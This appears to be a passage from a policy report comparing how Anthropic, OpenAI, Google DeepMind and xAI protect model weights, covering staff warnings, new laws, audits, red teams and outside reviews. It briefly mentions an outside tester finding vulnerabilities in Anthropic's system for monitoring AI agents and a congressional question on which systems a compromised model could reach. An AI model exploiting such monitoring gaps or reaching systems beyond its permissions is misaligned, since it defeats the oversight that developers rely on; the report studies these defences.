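The critic considered such a theft unlikely, since it would be a serious crime and would do enormous harm to any cloud company that got caught. His objection to the wording is stronger. If Anthropic employees and careful readers disagree about who the promise covers, it is too vague for an outsider to check. The February 2026 report still defines sophisticated insiders by their access to "systems that process model weights".

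### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

Other developers' promises are hard to compare. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that 11 companies' policies address security for model weights, but a policy can cover the subject in as little as a paragraph.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) recommends RAND's second security level for models with dangerous weapons or hacking abilities, the third for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and the fourth for models that could automate it. These targets are unusually precise because anyone can look up what each level involves. But RAND's second level does not cover insider threats, and the targets don't show what security Google has achieved.

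OpenAI is supposed to tighten security controls when it rates a model's risk "High", according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), and it gave GPT-5.6 that rating for cybersecurity. A spokesperson says the company's security program protects against insiders, cybercriminals and nation-states. That covers more attackers than Anthropic's standard, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI is more secure, because OpenAI is describing the attackers it tries to stop, while Anthropic's standard covers only those it expects to stop.

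xAI makes the boldest claim with the least detail. In its *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025, it states that its security is sufficient to prevent a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing critical model information. In the same month, it sued Xuechen Li for allegedly copying confidential files in July.

| Developer | Attackers it names | Access controls it describes | Evidence it has published |
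|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Most non-state attackers; insiders who can't reach the weights | Second approver, hardware keys, approved devices, hourly sign-in, egress limits | Redacted risk reports, including some failures |
| OpenAI | Insiders, criminals and states, with no stated level of protection | Multi-party approval, MFA, regular access reviews, limits on the rate of access | Descriptions, and a detailed report on the July intrusion |
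| Google DeepMind | Those in RAND's second to fourth levels, depending on the model | Security keys, least privilege, continuous access reviews | Targets and research proposals |
| xAI | Motivated non-state actors | Few details | A statement that its security is sufficient |

### Warnings from OpenAI's staff

Some of the best information about OpenAI's internal access came from its employees. In November 2026, Reuters cited five people familiar with the company's practices in an article that AsiaOne republished. They said that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's release in 2022, and that some of those staff came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

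Their main complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of many projects unrelated to their own work, because most of the code was in one repository. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it quickly. Sources also told Reuters that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments used to test models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). That complaint looks more serious after the July intrusion, which began in a testing environment.

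The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed executives about inadequate security months before the July intrusion. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Independent researchers also found several security flaws that OpenAI at first dismissed.

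OpenAI responds that it invests heavily in security, keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It had begun to restrict information by 2025, when SiliconANGLE (2025) cited a Financial Times report on stricter staff vetting and a system called "tenting" for internal projects. According to one of Reuters' sources, the executive Thibault Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. In November, OpenAI announced another round of security work with researchers from Cathedral, the startup that had just broken into Anthropic's business systems. It also said it would more than quadruple its rewards for reporting critical flaws, but gave no amounts.

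The sources are anonymous, and some of their complaints are years old. But five people gave similar accounts, and OpenAI objects more to the charge that it neglected security than to the description of how it organized its code. The accounts are good evidence that know-how circulated widely inside the company, but they are not evidence that the model weights did.

Outsiders could not have learned any of this from OpenAI's published commitments. Protecting employees who report problems is therefore a form of verification. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously and bars agreements that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

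### What four laws require

A law can require a company to publish a security framework, to have a particular control, or to let someone test that control. A company that publishes an excellent framework may not follow it well, and its security may be weak even if it does.

| Law | Publish a framework | Have a control | Have it tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | To the regulator in full; to the public in summary, where necessary | Adequate cybersecurity under the act; specific controls under the code | Under the code, red-team tests and, in some cases, outside reviews |
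| California's SB 53 | Yes | Whatever the company's framework promises | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | Much as in California | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | Much as in California | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

The EU's rules go furthest on access. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must state which attackers they defend against, including insiders. The chapter calls for MFA, a register of every device that holds unreleased weights, direct access for as few people as possible, and a review of access rights at least every six months. Companies may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. Anthropic,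 OpenAI and Google signed the code, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework describing how they protect unreleased weights against "internal or external parties", so it must cover insiders. The law does not specify any controls. A developer may redact details to protect its security or trade secrets if it explains why and keeps the full text for five years. A developer that violates its own framework, or makes materially false statements about following it, faces penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

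SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a checkpoint, the developer might not have to report it. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to learn how often weights are stolen.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Those audits could be a major improvement, but if auditors check a company only against its own framework, they can establish that it kept its promises but not that the promises were adequate.

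GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that companies' own policies served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's rules. The American laws therefore largely hold developers to promises the developers wrote, so a company that excludes more insiders from its framework can be punished for less. Lawyers also have a reason to prefer vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. The EU's list of controls is less vulnerable to these problems.

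### Certificates, red teams and outside reviewers

Anthropic holds several security certifications, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. Outside auditors carry out the assessments for both, but neither is designed to determine whether a skilled attacker could copy a model's weights.

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm uses general security criteria to assess the controls that a company has described. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date. For a Type 2 report, the auditors also test whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. For ISO 27001, the auditors examine how the company manages security: whether it assesses its risks, chooses controls to address them, assigns responsibility and fixes problems. In both cases, the company defines which systems the audit covers, so the audit may include its customer-facing service but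 leave out its research cluster.

Auditors also usually check a sample. Suppose engineers made 1,000 requests for weights in a year, and ten of them went through without a second approver. An auditor who examines 25 requests at random has about a 78% chance of missing all ten. Even if a sample of 25 contains no failures, the overall failure rate could be as high as 11% at the usual 95% confidence level. Sampling is a good way to find a control that staff routinely ignore, but it can miss a single unapproved read, which is all a thief needs to copy the weights.

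Red-team testers look for a single route to the model weights. They might start with an ordinary employee's laptop and try to copy a harmless file that the company has placed beside the real weights. They can combine a leaked key, an overly broad role and a forgotten server, each of which an auditor might consider minor. The test also shows whether anyone notices the attack and how quickly. If the testers fail, they may only have run out of time, or the company may have forbidden the routes a criminal would use. A failed attack is informative only if the company publishes the starting access, the time allowed and the methods it ruled out.

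Anthropic has let outsiders test some of its defenses. In early 2026, an employee of METR, which evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring AI agents. The employee found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them. The test did not cover the approval system for weights.

Outside reviewers can also read material withheld from the public. For a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version of the February report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. The review covered the section on automated research but not the appendix on weight security.

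Anthropic's policy now requires anyone conducting a full external review to have no financial interest in the company, see nearly everything, and be free to publish disagreements. But such a review is mandatory only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, or when the trust that oversees the company requests a review. A third party separately checks each year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but doesn't assess whether its security works.

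Legislators have had limited success getting answers by letter. In the US Congress, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) told Anthropic that its replies about the security incidents had not fully answered several questions, including which internal systems a compromised model could reach.

### Secrecy, trust and research speed

Companies have good reason to keep some details secret. If Anthropic published its caveats on the six controls, an attacker would know where to start. The location of decoy files, the exact egress limit and the list of unfixed exceptions are more useful to a thief than to the public.

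A company's unverified description of its security is weak evidence, because a company with poor security would write much the same thing. An independent test is stronger evidence, because a company with poor security is less likely to pass it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a reader initially thinks a developer is equally likely to have strong or weak security. If 95% of developers with strong security and 80% of those with weak security would publish an impressive list of controls, seeing the list should raise her estimate of strong security only from 50% to about 54%. If an independent red team would fail to reach the weights at 80% of the strong developers and 20% of the weak ones, a failed attempt alone would raise her estimate from 50% to 80%.

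Much of the information outsiders need to check a company's security would be of little use to an attacker. A company could publish how many people can read the weights, what share of reads had a second approver, how many exceptions remain open, and how long its last red team worked before someone noticed. It could give the remaining details to an independent reviewer who publishes a conclusion. Anthropic (2026) itself argues in a June policy proposal that "transparency alone is not sufficient" for advanced AI. The need for secrecy is therefore a good reason to choose reviewers carefully, but a weak reason to have none.

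Stronger controls also slow research. Reuters' sources said the controls take up engineers' time and could complicate OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned stock market listings. Open access to colleagues' work helps the companies recruit researchers and encourages new ideas. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is so intense.

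Some controls are much more burdensome than others. Hardware keys, a second approver for rare requests and better logs take up only a few minutes of researchers' time, so a developer has little excuse for lacking them. Dividing research into compartments is far more burdensome. Defending against the most capable states could be even more so, and some observers think it would halt a company's training of frontier models for months or even years. Delaying security work can also disrupt a company. OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work within weeks of an intrusion.
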